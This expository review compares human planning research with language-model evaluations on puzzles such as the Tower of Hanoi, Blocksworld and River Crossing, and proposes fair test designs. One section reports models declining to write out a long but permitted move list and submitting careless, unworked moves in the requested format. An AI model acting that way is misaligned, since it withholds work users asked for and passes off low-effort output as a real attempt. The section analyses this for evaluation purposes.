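People also divide long problems into shorter ones. Searching two four-move stretches separately involves 16 + 16 = 32 sequences, compared with 256 for all eight moves together. In *Interplay of approximate planning strategies*, Huys, Lally and colleagues (2015) modelled people's choices in a similar task and found that they divided it in a way that reduced the search almost as much as possible. Individuals also reused sequences of moves they had come to favour. Their errors on one problem can therefore depend on earlier problems, which is another reason to vary the order.

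People seem to choose subgoals that reduce the computation needed for planning without making the result much worse. In *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, the psychologist Carlos Correa and colleagues (2023) asked 806 people about subgoals in 30 small networks of connected points, and their choices fitted this account. The best single predictor of whether people chose a point was how many of the shortest routes between other points passed through it. By this measure, a traveller planning trips across a city with one bridge would choose the bridge as a subgoal.

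People also decide how much planning is worth doing. In *Rational use of cognitive resources in human planning*, Callaway, van Opheusden and colleagues (2022) had participants use a mouse to uncover the rewards along possible routes, which showed what they examined and when they stopped. Their behaviour broadly matched a model in which people weigh the benefit of further planning against the effort it takes. No single rule of thumb fitted as well, though participants also departed from the model in systematic ways. A participant who stops early may be able to search deeper but think it isn't worth the effort, so pay and instructions can change the depth at which people start to fail.

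### Putting models on the same axes

Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, varied the structure of Blocksworld problems systematically. Each problem has a number of towers, a range of tower heights and a set S of target blocks that the solver must stack in a given order. If the targets start in separate towers and the lowest one is already on the table once uncovered, the shortest plan has

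2 × (total number of blocks on top of the targets) + 2 × (number of targets − 1)

actions. The solver needs two actions to move each covering block to the table, and two to place each target except the lowest. In the smallest problem of one set, two targets lie under seven and three blocks, so the shortest plan has 2 × 10 + 2 × 1 = 22 actions.

The main model was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, a reasoning model. It received one worked example and had to write out the complete plan, which a program then checked. The results are in the appendix.

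| Problem set | What grows | Valid plans | Shortest plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| High Towers | Height of 12 towers, with one target | 13 of 48 | 13 of 48 |
| Harvest | Number of towers, with one target in each | 14 of 43 | 9 of 43 |
| Interleaved Harvest | Number of towers, with two targets in each | 18 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
| Grand Challenge | Number of towers, height and number of targets | 16 of 33 | 16 of 33 |

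The main text gives a success rate of about 58% for both Harvest sets, which conflicts with these counts. The totals also depend on how many very large problems the researchers included, so the shape of the decline is more informative than the totals.

In High Towers, the model solved all eight problems with towers up to about 150 blocks high, five of the next eight, up to about 310 blocks, and none of the remaining 32. In eight of its first nine failures, the invalid plan had exactly as many actions as the shortest valid one. This suggests that the model found the right approach but made an execution error, either naming a wrong block or losing its place. A constant rate of such errors cannot explain all the failures. A rate of about one per thousand actions would account for the three failures among the second eight problems, but at that rate the model should also have solved roughly half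 of the next six, and it solved none of them. Either errors became more frequent on long plans or the model ran into some other limit on length.

By the psychologists' count, a target under 300 blocks has a search depth of 300. But the table always has room, so the solver can put each covering block there without comparing alternatives. In the Tower of London, space is limited, and a badly placed ball blocks a later move. High Towers therefore tests whether a model can trace and write out a long sequence, and provides little evidence about the kind of depth that makes people fail. The study tested no people, so how their performance changes with depth on these problems is unknown.

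Interleaved Harvest comes closer to the human difficulty. Each tower holds two targets, and the solver has to alternate between towers to build the goal stack efficiently. The share of valid plans was about the same as in plain Harvest (36% against 33%), but the share of shortest plans fell from 21% to 10%. With 12 towers, for example, the model used 182 actions when 152 would have been enough. A solver can usually recover from a bad ordering in Blocksworld by temporarily putting blocks on the table, so an evaluator who accepts any valid plan will miss this effect of subgoal structure.

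In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025), the largest Blocksworld problem in the test set has 477 blocks. The longest plan, at 1,194 steps, came from LAMA, a conventional planning program. The paper reports neither figure as a model's result, but Bohnet and colleagues mistakenly credit earlier work with showing that models can solve problems of up to that size, with valid plans of up to that length.

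Corrêa and colleagues gave AI models 45 new Blocksworld problems, with one attempt at each and no tools. Gemini 3 Pro solved 35, Gemini 3.1 Pro 34 and GPT-5 21. The best of three conventional planners solved 29 with half an hour per problem. GPT-5 also produced a valid plan of 1,729 steps in Miconic, a domain where an elevator takes passengers to their floors.

Block counts and plan lengths are poor measures of planning for models as well. In High Towers, Gemini 3 Pro solved a problem with 12 towers of about 310 blocks each, over 3,600 in all, because only one tower mattered. In Corrêa and colleagues' Blocksworld problems, the Gemini models often put every block on the table and then built the target from scratch, which takes fewer than 4n actions for n blocks and requires no search. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 36 of 45 Miconic problems, for which LAMA's plans ran to 1,438 steps. It solved only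 25 of 45 in Floortile, where robots must paint tiles without blocking their own way and LAMA's longest plan had 62 steps. LAMA solved only ten of the Floortile problems, so the others may need longer plans, but with a difference in length this large, it is unlikely to be chance that the model did better in the domain with longer plans.

Models may also struggle with different parts of planning than people do. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, tested models of up to 27 billion parameters on 1,040 questions of eight types. Some were about which actions were legal or what state would follow. Others were about whether the solver could ever reach a certain state, or which subgoals, called landmarks, every successful plan had to achieve.

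Huang and colleagues compared statistical models with one underlying ability and with several. The best balance of fit and simplicity came from a model with two abilities, in which the chance of a correct answer is

P = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂).

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the solver's abilities, b₁ and b₂ are the question's difficulty on each, and σ converts any number into a probability. If the two probabilities are 0.9 and 0.3, the solver succeeds 27% of the time, and strength in one ability cannot make up for weakness in the other. Larger models and longer reasoning improved the ability tied to legal actions and next states, but hardly improved the one tied to reachability and landmarks. Adding the second ability only modestly raised accuracy in predicting unseen answers, from 84.7% to 86.1%, and the largest models might not show the same split. Still, this result gives evaluators a reason to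 test subgoals separately from legal moves.

### A test grid

The four-disk Tower of London is small enough for an evaluator to separate these features. With pegs that hold two, three and four disks, it has 264 arrangements, so a program can check every pair of start and target arrangements and record the solution length, search depth, clarity of the goal order, number of shortest solutions, and any traps or goal-subgoal conflicts. The evaluator can then pick problems of equal length that differ in only one other feature. Some combinations of features may not exist, as McKinlay and colleagues found with three balls, and testing those combinations would require a larger puzzle.

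The next table gives the expected success rates of different solvers on five-move problems. "Shallow" means one preparatory move and "deep" means two. The human rows follow from Köstering and colleagues' estimates, so a study of other people would need its own baseline. The other rows are calculations.

| Solver | Shallow, clear order | Shallow, ambiguous order | Deep, clear order | Deep, ambiguous order |
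|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger human subgroup | 76% | 62% | 59% | 49% |
| Smaller human subgroup | 71% | 55% | 0% | 0% |
| Perfect planner with a 5% slip rate per move | 77% | 77% | 77% | 77% |
| Complete search with enough time | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In the smaller human subgroup, success is fairly high up to a certain depth and then drops sharply, as expected of a solver that looks a fixed distance ahead. In the larger subgroup, success falls by some fraction with each added demand. The solver with random slips is indistinguishable from people on shallow problems with a clear order and differs from them only on deeper or more ambiguous problems.

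Separate problems should test traps and conflicts, with search depth and goal order held constant. A greedy solver, which takes any move that puts a piece in its goal position, should do well without traps and fail whenever a trap makes such a move available too early. A complete search should still find a solution, although it may take longer. Based on McKinlay and colleagues' results, people should do much worse on problems with traps or conflicts.

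McKinlay and colleagues' set of trap problems has two problems per cell, which is too few for this purpose because one odd problem could produce the whole difference. Ten or more per cell would be safer, with every participant attempting problems from all cells. For both people and models, the evaluator should record whether each plan is valid and whether it is the shortest.

Evaluators can then use Blocksworld to control for plan length. Each extra block placed on a target adds two actions but no new decision, as long as there is room to put the block down. The success rate of the slipping planner in the table would fall from 77% at five actions to 60% at ten and 36% at twenty. If a model's success rate falls as steeply on these padded problems as on problems of the same length that require deeper search, the evaluator has no reason to blame search depth.

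## Varying the load on working memory

A problem that requires deeper search usually also requires the solver to remember more, so either demand could explain why success falls with depth. An evaluator can separate the two by keeping the puzzle the same and changing the working memory load, the amount of information a solver must hold and update at one time. Psychologists do this by rewording the puzzle, hiding the board or giving people a second task. These changes may affect language models differently, because a model has access to its prompt and everything it has written.

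### The Tower of Hanoi with monsters

In 1985, Kenneth Kotovsky, John Hayes and Herbert Simon published experiments on puzzles with the same structure as the three-disk Tower of Hanoi but a different cover story. Kotovsky and Kushmerick's *Processing Constraints and Problem Difficulty* (1991) gives the rules for two of these puzzles. Three monsters of different sizes hold three globes of different sizes, and each monster must end up with a globe of its own size.

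In Monster Move, the monsters pass globes to each other. A monster with two globes can pass on only the larger one, and no monster can receive a globe while holding a larger one. The monsters correspond to the pegs and the globes to the disks. In Monster Change, each monster keeps its globe but can change the globe's size. If two globes are the same size, only the larger monster can change its globe, and no monster can change its globe to the size of a larger monster's globe. Here the monsters correspond to the disks and the three globe sizes to the pegs.

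All these versions have the same 27 arrangements and the same moves between them, so search depth can't explain any difference in difficulty. Yet people took about twice as long to solve Monster Change as Monster Move, and the hardest version in the 1985 experiments took up to 16 times as long as the version with real disks.

Kotovsky, Hayes and Simon attributed this to what people have to imagine when they check whether a move is legal. Comparing globes held by different monsters takes longer than comparing two held by the same monster, because the solver has to keep one of them in mind. In Monster Change, the solver must also imagine the globe at its new size before comparing it. These delays are too short to account for the whole difference in solution time, but the load also kept people from planning even two moves together, so their moves had no clear direction.

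Kotovsky and Kushmerick turned this account into a computer program with room for about five items in working memory. The load is the number of objects and places the solver must imagine, plus the open subgoals and the load from the rule it is checking. When the load reaches five, each item has a 50% chance of being lost, and this chance rises steeply as the load increases further. At first, the rule about where a globe may go counts as four items in Monster Move and five in Monster Change, where it fills working memory before the solver has imagined any globes. Each time the program breaks a rule, it may learn that rule, which then counts as one item. Kotovsky and Kushmerick set the chance of learning at 60% in Monster Move and 30% in Monster Change, so learning a rule takes an average of 1.7 violations in Monster Move and 3.3 in Monster Change.

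The program made about as many moves as people did, which isn't surprising given how its settings were chosen. A better test is whether it made the same moves from the same positions. The program's choices correlated with people's at 0.70 on average, compared with 0.44 for a program that moved at random.

People solved these puzzles in two phases. At first they moved slowly, broke rules and made no progress towards the goal. Once they knew the rules well enough to plan two moves at a time, they finished either version in about a minute. Over the whole attempt, more than 40% of their moves in Monster Change and just over a third in Monster Move were illegal, so illegal moves are a common human failure under a heavy memory load.

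The order of difficulty stayed the same under more uniform conditions. Gunzelmann and Blessing (2000), in *Why Are Some Problems Easy?*, gave 37 people 12 problems in each of three versions, all displayed in the same style. Monster Move was still the hardest and the ordinary tower the easiest. People got faster as they went from one version to the next, although only two could accurately describe what the versions had in common.

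### Remembering a position and imagining the next one

Physical objects can enforce some of the rules, so people don't have to remember them. Zhang and Norman (1994), in *Representations in Distributed Cognitive Tasks*, had 18 students solve the puzzle with oranges on plates, with rings on pegs and with cups full of coffee. With oranges, the students had to remember all three rules. Pegs make it impossible to take a ring from under another, and a small cup placed on a larger one would spill the coffee. The version with oranges was the hardest, and every error in the experiment broke a rule that the students had to remember.

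Memory load can also change which problems are hardest. When the objects enforced all but one of the rules, adding rules made the puzzle harder. When students had to remember every rule, a version with four rules was easier than one with three, possibly because they could no longer plan and the extra rule left them fewer ways to go wrong. The groups were small, but the result suggests that a difficulty ranking based on people using real disks may not hold for a model working from a text description.

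Lewis and Spoor (1993), in *Thinking With a Mouse*, dispute that memory makes Monster Change hard. Students who could change the globes by clicking on a screen solved it in half the time of those who used pencil and paper. In the 1985 experiments, inflatable monsters showed people the current position but did little to help those without training. Lewis and Spoor conclude that people have no trouble remembering the position but struggle to imagine what will happen next, because real objects don't change size.

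Their comparison is weak because the paper group had only six people. It also doesn't rule out a memory explanation, since Kotovsky and Kushmerick count imagining a changed globe as a load on working memory. It does suggest that storing a position and updating it are separate demands, and that updating was harder here. The students who clicked could also call up the rules at any time, yet one group of them still took 23 minutes on average, so remembering the rules can't be the whole difficulty.

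*The effect of mode of presentation on Tower of Hanoi problem solving* (Fansher, Shah and Hélie, 2022) provides the clearest evidence on hiding the board. In its second experiment, 371 young adults who did not know the puzzle solved it with four disks and then with five. Some saw a board that changed with every move, while others saw only a picture of the start and the goal and had to track the disks in their heads.

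| | Finished with visible board | Finished mentally | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four disks | 95.5% | 87.6% | 8 points |
| Five disks | 87.4% | 55.3% | 32 points |

Hiding the board lowered the percentage of people who finished far more with five disks than with four, partly because percentages close to 100% leave little room for differences. Odds, the number of successes per failure, avoid this problem. With four disks, the odds of finishing were 3.0 times as high when the board was visible as when it was hidden. With five disks, they were 5.6 times as high. Only nine people failed with four disks and a visible board, so the difference between 3.0 and 5.6 could be due to chance.

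The time limit also makes the result harder to interpret. People had 15 minutes per puzzle and, on five disks, took about 14 seconds per move without the board and 5 seconds with it. At those speeds they could make about 64 moves without the board and 172 with it, when the shortest solution takes 31. Some of those who failed may have run out of time. People without the board could also press a key to see the current position for ten seconds, and did so about 15 times on average, so they weren't working entirely from memory in the "mental" condition. Those who finished five disks without the board used fewer moves than those who finished with it. Fansher and colleagues take this as a sign of more careful planning, though it may be partly because weaker solvers in the mental group didn't finish.

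*Co-thought gesturing supports more complex problem solving* (Eielts, Pouw and colleagues, 2018), a smaller study, measured people's memory directly. Its 73 students had two and a half minutes to plan a solution with the tower out of reach before carrying it out. With three disks, 82.2% used the fewest possible moves, but with four disks only 37.7% did. (The paper gives the four-disk minimum as 14 moves, but it is 15.) The longer solution can't explain this drop by itself. If people made errors at a constant rate per move, 82.2% success over seven moves would imply about 66% over 15.

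The students also took a test of memory for visual patterns. Those who scored higher solved the four-disk puzzle faster (r = −0.57), while the correlation for three disks was weak (−0.19) and could be due to chance. Visual memory clearly mattered more for the four-disk puzzle, though it may have mattered for both. The paper concludes that it mattered only for four disks, but in the paper's regression for three disks, which also accounts for gestures, visual memory has a p-value of 0.03, below the usual threshold of 0.05. Students with poor visual memory solved the four-disk puzzle faster if they had pointed at the pegs while planning, which suggests that gestures can serve as a memory aid.

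### Peak load, second tasks and suspended goals

The number of disks is a crude measure of load. Andrews and colleagues, whose stroke study is described above, counted how many things a solver must relate in a single decision. In the starting position described earlier, yellow is on white on the left peg and blue is on black on the right. To move blue to the middle, the solver must relate two things, a disk and a peg. Moving white to the right requires clearing yellow away first, so the solver must relate white, its destination and a temporary place for yellow. If yellow must then return to the left peg, the solver must relate four things, about as many as young adults can handle.

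This measure rates a problem's complexity by its hardest step, so a long plan made of simple steps has low complexity. It captures the peak load, not the total amount of work. Fourteen people with frontal lobe damage did worse than healthy controls at all three levels of complexity, while 29 people with strokes elsewhere did worse only at the highest. Scores on a separate reasoning test that varies the same kind of complexity also predicted success. But the more complex problems were usually longer too, so these results don't show that peak load alone caused the failures.

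Giving people a second task to do during the puzzle provides more direct evidence, because the puzzle itself stays the same. *The Role of Memory in the Tower of London Task* (Phillips, Wynn and colleagues, 1999) tested 36 adults and found that demanding second tasks, whether verbal or spatial, made them worse at the puzzle. They did better during articulatory suppression, which means repeating something aloud so that inner speech is difficult.

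*The Roles of Private Speech and Inner Speech in Planning* found the opposite effect in 30 children, whose scores fell under articulatory suppression when they were forced to plan ahead. The studies differ in both age and instructions, and either could explain the conflicting results. Children who have to commit to a plan may need to talk themselves through the moves, while adults who are free to plan as they go may gain little from it. *Age, working memory, and the Tower of London task* (Phillips, Gilhooly and colleagues) found that older adults relied more on verbal and spatial memory than young adults did. A human baseline for memory load therefore applies only to people of a similar age who received similar instructions.

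Solvers also have to remember what they were trying to do. In 2002, Erik Altmann and Gregory Trafton proposed that a suspended goal fades like any other memory unless the person has strengthened it beforehand, and that a cue can bring it back. In the Tower of Hanoi, the disks can act as cues. Hiding the board could therefore cause people to try illegal moves because they have forgotten the position, or to make legal moves that bring them no closer to a solution because they have forgotten the goal.

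### What a model can reread and what it must compute at once

A language model produces each token in one forward pass through the layers of its network, and every later pass can use the tokens already written. If a reasoning trace contains "disk 3 is on peg B", the model doesn't have to hold that fact in memory as a person would, though it may still fail to use the line or may rely on an outdated one. But each pass has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps the model can work out before it has to write something down. Working within a single pass is the closest a model comes to solving a puzzle in its head.

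The limit depends partly on training. In *The Depth Ceiling* (2026), models trained on problems of a single depth, with credit only for getting every step right, learned to plan more steps in one pass than earlier research had suggested they could. But they fell well short of models trained on a mix of easier and harder problems. With mixed training, even small models have planned at least 15 steps almost perfectly in a single pass. So a low score without written reasoning doesn't show that the network is incapable of more.

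Models that learn from ordinary text seem to look less far ahead. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) studied Qwen-3 models of up to 14 billion parameters. Some represented an upcoming word such as "accountant" early enough to write "an" instead of "a" before it, and larger models did this better. Even the large models seldom planned far ahead when completing rhyming couplets.

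Writing out their reasoning also matters when reasoning models solve harder problems. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) found that on problems with several dependent steps, a model's internal state reliably predicted the exact answer only in the last one or two steps of its written reasoning. On simple problems, the internal state could contain a rough idea of the answer from the start. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that how far ahead models plan depends on the task. It also found that models keep some information about correct continuations they don't use. These experiments did not compare the models with people, so they can't show whether the two have similar limits.

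Even with its reasoning trace switched off, a model that lists its moves can reread them to see how far it has got. To test planning without written reasoning more strictly on the puzzles people solve, evaluators can ask for a single short answer, such as the first move of the shortest solution. The three-ball Tower of London has only two to four legal moves from any position, so a model would often guess correctly. Evaluators would need to use many problems or ask a further question, such as how many moves the solution takes.

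They would also need people to answer the same questions. Estimating from published studies how long each problem takes a person would be less work, but the reported times can vary widely. For Monster Change, different studies reported averages of 14, 29 and 42 minutes for people without the clickable display. Such estimates could support a rough statement, for instance that a model immediately answers problems that take people minutes. They can't show which problems people fail, or whether extra memory load hurts people and the model in the same way.

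### Mystery Blocksworld and the monsters

The best-known change of cover story for models is Mystery Blocksworld, which keeps the rules of Blocksworld but renames its actions and relations. In the version from *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026), "on" becomes "pred7" and "stack" becomes "act3". The prompt doesn't mention the change, so the model is meant to work from the formal rules alone, but the printed prompt still includes a comment reading "Blocks planning domain". An evaluator testing whether a model can plan without familiar names should remove such clues.

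Older models did very badly when researchers replaced the names in planning problems with meaningless ones. In Corrêa and colleagues' tests across a range of planning domains, GPT-4.1 solved 20 problems with the usual names and none with meaningless ones. GPT-5 solved 205 with the usual names and about three quarters as many, 152, with meaningless ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only a little accuracy, but it wrote far more reasoning and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens. Its reasoning also showed that it had recognised four of the domains despite the new names, so some of its success may have come from seeing similar problems in training.

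Bohnet and colleagues instead rewrote Blocksworld as a puzzle about changing the links in a graph. Gemini 3 Pro did worse on the graph version overall but sometimes solved graph problems harder than the Blocksworld problems it could solve. Bohnet and colleagues think the lower scores come from the unfamiliar presentation.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's extra reasoning looks a bit like the extra time people spend on monster puzzles, but the disguises make different things harder. Renaming takes away the meaning of the words but leaves the rules in the prompt, where the model can reread them. A person with the scrambled rules on a card could recover the original puzzle by writing notes such as "stack" next to "act3". Monster Change uses ordinary words, and people find it hard because they have to imagine globes changing size while checking unfamiliar rules.

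A fair comparison would test both people and models on both kinds of disguised puzzle. Monster Move and Monster Change both use familiar words, so meaningless names couldn't explain a model taking longer or failing more often on Monster Change. The puzzles are well known, so evaluators should replace the monsters and globes with new objects. If a model does equally well on both versions while people still take twice as long on Monster Change, whatever makes that version harder for people doesn't limit the model on puzzles of this size. Testing people on Mystery Blocksworld, with and without a rule card, would show how much of the effect of renaming is specific to models.

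### Crossing memory aids with difficulty

The most informative experiment varies memory aids and difficulty together, for people and for the model.

| Condition | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Visible board | The screen shows the new position after each move | The prompt gives the new position after each move |
| Notes | Only start and goal shown, with pen and paper | Only start and goal given, with a reasoning trace |
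| No aid | Only start and goal shown, with a list of past moves | Only start and goal given, with moves written directly |

People in the no-aid condition can see their past moves, to match the model, which can reread its own. The model should not write out its reasoning in the visible-board condition, or the evaluator won't know whether the board or the reasoning helped. An extra condition, in which the model sees the board and also writes out its reasoning, shows what the reasoning adds when the position is already available.

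Problems should differ in their peak load on working memory but require the same number of moves. Four-disk Tower of London problems work well because an evaluator can choose some where each move can be worked out on its own and others where the solver must set a disk aside and bring it back. A separate set of long but simple problems would show how much of the failure comes from length. Everyone should attempt all the conditions in varied order, because Fansher and colleagues found that people who had solved the four-disk puzzle mentally were more likely to finish the five-disk one afterwards. A limit on the number of moves is better than a short time limit, which penalises people for thinking longer when they can't see the board.

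If working memory is limited, losing aids should harm performance more on complex problems than on simple ones. The next table gives invented results for people and three models.

| Solver | Board, simple | Board, complex | No aid, simple | No aid, complex | Odds ratio, simple | Odds ratio, complex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95% | 85% | 85% | 45% | 3.4 | 6.9 |
| Model P | 97% | 88% | 90% | 50% | 3.6 | 7.3 |
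| Model Q | 97% | 88% | 62% | 27% | 20 | 20 |
| Model R | 97% | 88% | 96% | 87% | 1.3 | 1.1 |

The odds ratio compares success with the board and without it. For people and for model P, it roughly doubles on complex problems, as expected from a shared limit. Model Q depends heavily on the board, but equally at both levels of complexity, so it probably has trouble tracking the position whatever it is planning. Model R doesn't need the board on these problems. It may still have a limit, but finding it would require harder problems.

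Such a doubling is hard to detect. If the true human rates were those in the table, an evaluator would need about 600 independent results in each of the four conditions for an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. About half of the uncertainty comes from the easiest condition, where only one person in 20 fails. Making all the problems slightly harder would therefore reduce the number of participants needed.

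The table alone can't establish that people and a model share a limit, even for model P. If they do, notes should also recover much of the performance each group lost without the board, the same problems should benefit most, and the errors should match. If people without the board mostly attempt illegal moves while the model makes legal moves towards the wrong goal, they are losing different information, even if their success rates are identical.

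Evaluators could also adapt the second-task experiments, in which adults got worse at the Tower of London when the second task was demanding but not when they only had to repeat something. They could ask the model to write a fixed word after every move in one condition and to keep a running total of given numbers in another, with the same amount of extra text in both. If the running total lowers the model's score more than the fixed word does, and the effect is largest on complex problems, that would be evidence of a comparable limit. If both tasks lower the score equally, the interruptions themselves are the more likely cause.

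## Ruling out failures caused by the test conditions

A model can fail a planning puzzle because the evaluator set a problem with no solution, allowed too little space for the answer, or asked for so many moves that an error was almost certain. These failures look the same as a failure to plan in a table of scores. The dispute over Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* is a well-documented example, because critics raised all three objections, Apple's researchers replied, and other groups ran some of the tests missing from the paper.

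### Four puzzles and a collapse

Shojaee and colleagues made four puzzles steadily larger and recorded where models stopped solving them. Two were the Tower of Hanoi and Blocksworld. In the third, Checker Jumping, n red and n blue checkers face each other in a row with one empty square between them, and the solver must swap the two groups. Checkers move only forward, by sliding into the empty square or jumping over one checker of the other colour. The shortest solution takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. In the fourth, River Crossing, n actors and their n agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is also there.

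The reasoning models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, all from early 2025. Shojaee and colleagues compared the first two with counterparts that don't write a reasoning trace. Each model attempted each puzzle size 25 times without tools, and the Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens. An answer counted as wrong if it contained even one illegal move.

On the smallest puzzles, the standard models did as well as the reasoning models or better. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, and every model scored close to zero on large ones. On the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to collapse at seven or eight disks, which need 127 and 255 moves. On River Crossing, they mostly failed with three or more pairs, even though the three-pair puzzle takes only 11 moves.

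Two other findings suggested that length wasn't the only problem. Reasoning traces grew with puzzle size at first, but became shorter as models neared the size where their accuracy collapsed, even though most were well below their token limits. When Shojaee and colleagues put a solution procedure in the prompt, accuracy collapsed at about the same sizes. They concluded that the models had trouble carrying out logical steps as well as finding them.

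The experiment with the supplied procedure is less informative than it looks, because models very probably already knew the recursive solution to the Tower of Hanoi, so repeating it in the prompt would add little. Shojaee and colleagues answer that the same thing happened on Checker Jumping, which is less familiar. But the procedure they supplied there is an exhaustive search that tries every possible move and backs up when stuck, so a model following it still has to search. A better test would supply a rule that gives the next move directly, such as the alternating rule for the Tower of Hanoi.

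### Room for the answer

The most widely shared reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025). The AI model Claude Opus wrote most of it. The news site The Decoder reports that Lawsen meant it as a joke and that it was full of errors, but some of its points are correct and easy to check.

A model may fail because a long solution doesn't fit into the space allowed. At Lawsen's estimate of ten tokens per move, the list of moves takes 2,550 tokens for eight disks, about 41,000 for 12 and about 82,000 for 13. With a limit of 64,000 tokens, no model could have written out the solution for 13 disks. Shojaee and colleagues have since removed all problems with more than 12 disks. But the limit can't explain a collapse at eight disks, and Lawsen concedes that most models failed well before reaching it. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*,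 also put the ceiling at 13 disks, but they wrongly say that this matches the failures Shojaee and colleagues reported.

The instructions could have made models run out of tokens sooner. Shojaee and colleagues told models to include the complete list of moves whenever they explored a solution in the reasoning trace. A budget of 64,000 tokens holds 25 copies of the eight-disk list and six of the ten-disk list, but only one of the 12-disk list. The 12-disk results are therefore hard to interpret, but models had plenty of room at eight disks.

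### Models that decline to write the list

A model may also treat an answer as too long to write, regardless of the actual limit. Chan (2025), in *Beware General Claims about Generalizable Reasoning*, repeated the Tower of Hanoi test and read the answers. With nine or more disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that the task would take too many tokens, gave the correct algorithm, and then listed wrong moves without working them out. Claude Opus 4 regularly refused to attempt ten disks by hand and called the task "extremely tedious and error prone".

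This is a simpler explanation for the shrinking traces than a limit on reasoning, at least from nine disks on. It also exposes a problem with the scoring. Shojaee and colleagues analysed only answers in the requested format, which would exclude a plain refusal. But if a model declined to solve the puzzle properly and then wrote a careless list in that format, the list would count as a failed plan.

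Declining can't explain all the failures, because the collapse began at seven or eight disks and Chan saw this behaviour only from nine. An evaluator can measure its effect by counting refusals and abbreviated lists separately, then repeating those problems with an instruction to write every move and an assurance that the answer will fit. *Lost in Context* (2026) studies the behaviour itself, using Tower of Hanoi prompts to look for "context anxiety" and to examine how models estimate the effort a task will take.

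### Problems with no solution

River Crossing has a solution for any number of pairs if the boat holds four people. With a three-person boat, it has a solution for at most five pairs, and with a two-person boat, at most three. Shojaee and colleagues used a three-person boat for all the larger problems, so the original test included unsolvable problems with six or more pairs, and a model that correctly answered "impossible" scored zero on them.

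Shojaee and colleagues now report only problems with fewer than six pairs. They argue that their conclusion still holds because most models already failed at three pairs. This is a fair reply for the models they tested, but it doesn't explain why those models failed at such a short problem. Chan found that models seemed to do much better on the three-pair puzzle when it used its common names, "jealous husbands" or "missionaries and cannibals", than when it used actors and agents. They sometimes gave the right answer even when their trace had not found it, which suggests that they remembered the solution. The unfamiliar names may therefore have made the puzzle test search instead of recall, and evaluators would need to use equally unfamiliar names when testing people.

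Evaluators also can't automatically give credit for the answer "impossible". In tests by Khan and colleagues, the reasoning model o4-mini, working without tools, sometimes declared solvable problems logically impossible after a long and faulty search. To make a test fair, evaluators could mix solvable and unsolvable problems, tell both people and models about the mix, and score the two kinds of problem separately.

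In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable River Crossing problems, ten times each. The model reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat that held four. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat that held three.

The 100-pair problem is long but needs almost no planning. Two pairs cross, one pair brings the boat back, and repeating this gets everyone across in 197 crossings without separating any actor from their agent. Five pairs with a three-person boat can't cross this way, and few routes lead to a solution. As with the Blocksworld towers described earlier, a larger puzzle can be easier, so the number of pairs is a poor measure of difficulty when looking for a collapse.

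Instructions that don't match the scoring can cause a milder version of the same problem. Lawsen quotes a Blocksworld prompt that required the minimum sequence of moves, although the checker accepted any legal solution. Finding a shortest plan can be much harder than finding a valid one, so a model may have worked to meet a requirement that didn't affect its score. The revised paper's prompt requires only a sequence of moves.

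### Tools, and methods in place of moves

Khan and colleagues argue that banning code forces a model to write out thousands of steps when it would normally write a program. They compared two models on River Crossing with 20 pairs and a boat that holds four, and let both run Python. GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, ran a flawed strategy and submitted an invalid answer. The reasoning model o4-mini also started with a flawed strategy, but it detected the failure in its simulation, switched to moving people in pairs and solved the problem. These are single conversations, so they show what the models can do but not how often they do it.

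Lawsen asked several models for a short program that prints the 32,767-move solution for 15 disks. Nearly all the answers were correct and used under 5,000 tokens, although there were too few trials to estimate the success rate reliably.

Shojaee and colleagues reply that models have probably seen standard programs for these puzzles in training, so allowing code wouldn't show whether a model understands the problem. They compare this to a teacher who asks students to solve an integral by hand despite already knowing the answer. A correct Tower of Hanoi program is indeed weak evidence that a model can plan, because the model can recall it, but a wrong list of a thousand moves is equally weak evidence that it can't.

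An evaluator can avoid both problems by asking for a method that solves an altered puzzle, such as one where the disks start in an unusual arrangement or the largest disk can't use one of the pegs until the end. A program then runs the method and checks the result. The evaluator can also ask for a single move deep in a long solution. In the standard ten-disk puzzle, disk 1 moves on every odd-numbered move, disk 2 on every move whose number can be halved exactly once, and so on. Move 100 shifts disk 3, because 100 can be halved exactly twice. Someone who understands this pattern can answer without writing out the first 99 moves.

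If the people in a comparison had only pen and paper, the model's score with code belongs in a separate column. Khan and colleagues recommend always testing models both with and without code, which also shows how much of a failure comes from carrying out the steps.

### What small slips do over a long plan

The solver described earlier, which knows the procedure perfectly but sometimes slips, completes m moves with probability p^m, where p is its reliability per move, as long as slips are independent and stay uncorrected. At 99.9% per move, it finishes the 127 moves for seven disks 88% of the time and the 1,023 moves for ten disks 36% of the time. The reverse calculation gives the length at which success falls to a chosen level s, as Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, work out:

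m = ln(s) / ln(p).

A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time has a 50% chance of completing 693 moves without a slip. At 99.99%, it has the same chance of completing about 6,930 moves. Since each added disk doubles the number of moves, a model that slips a tenth as often can handle only 3.3 more disks. Two models that fail at nine and 12 disks can therefore differ nearly tenfold in how often they slip, and a small change in reliability may not change the disk count.

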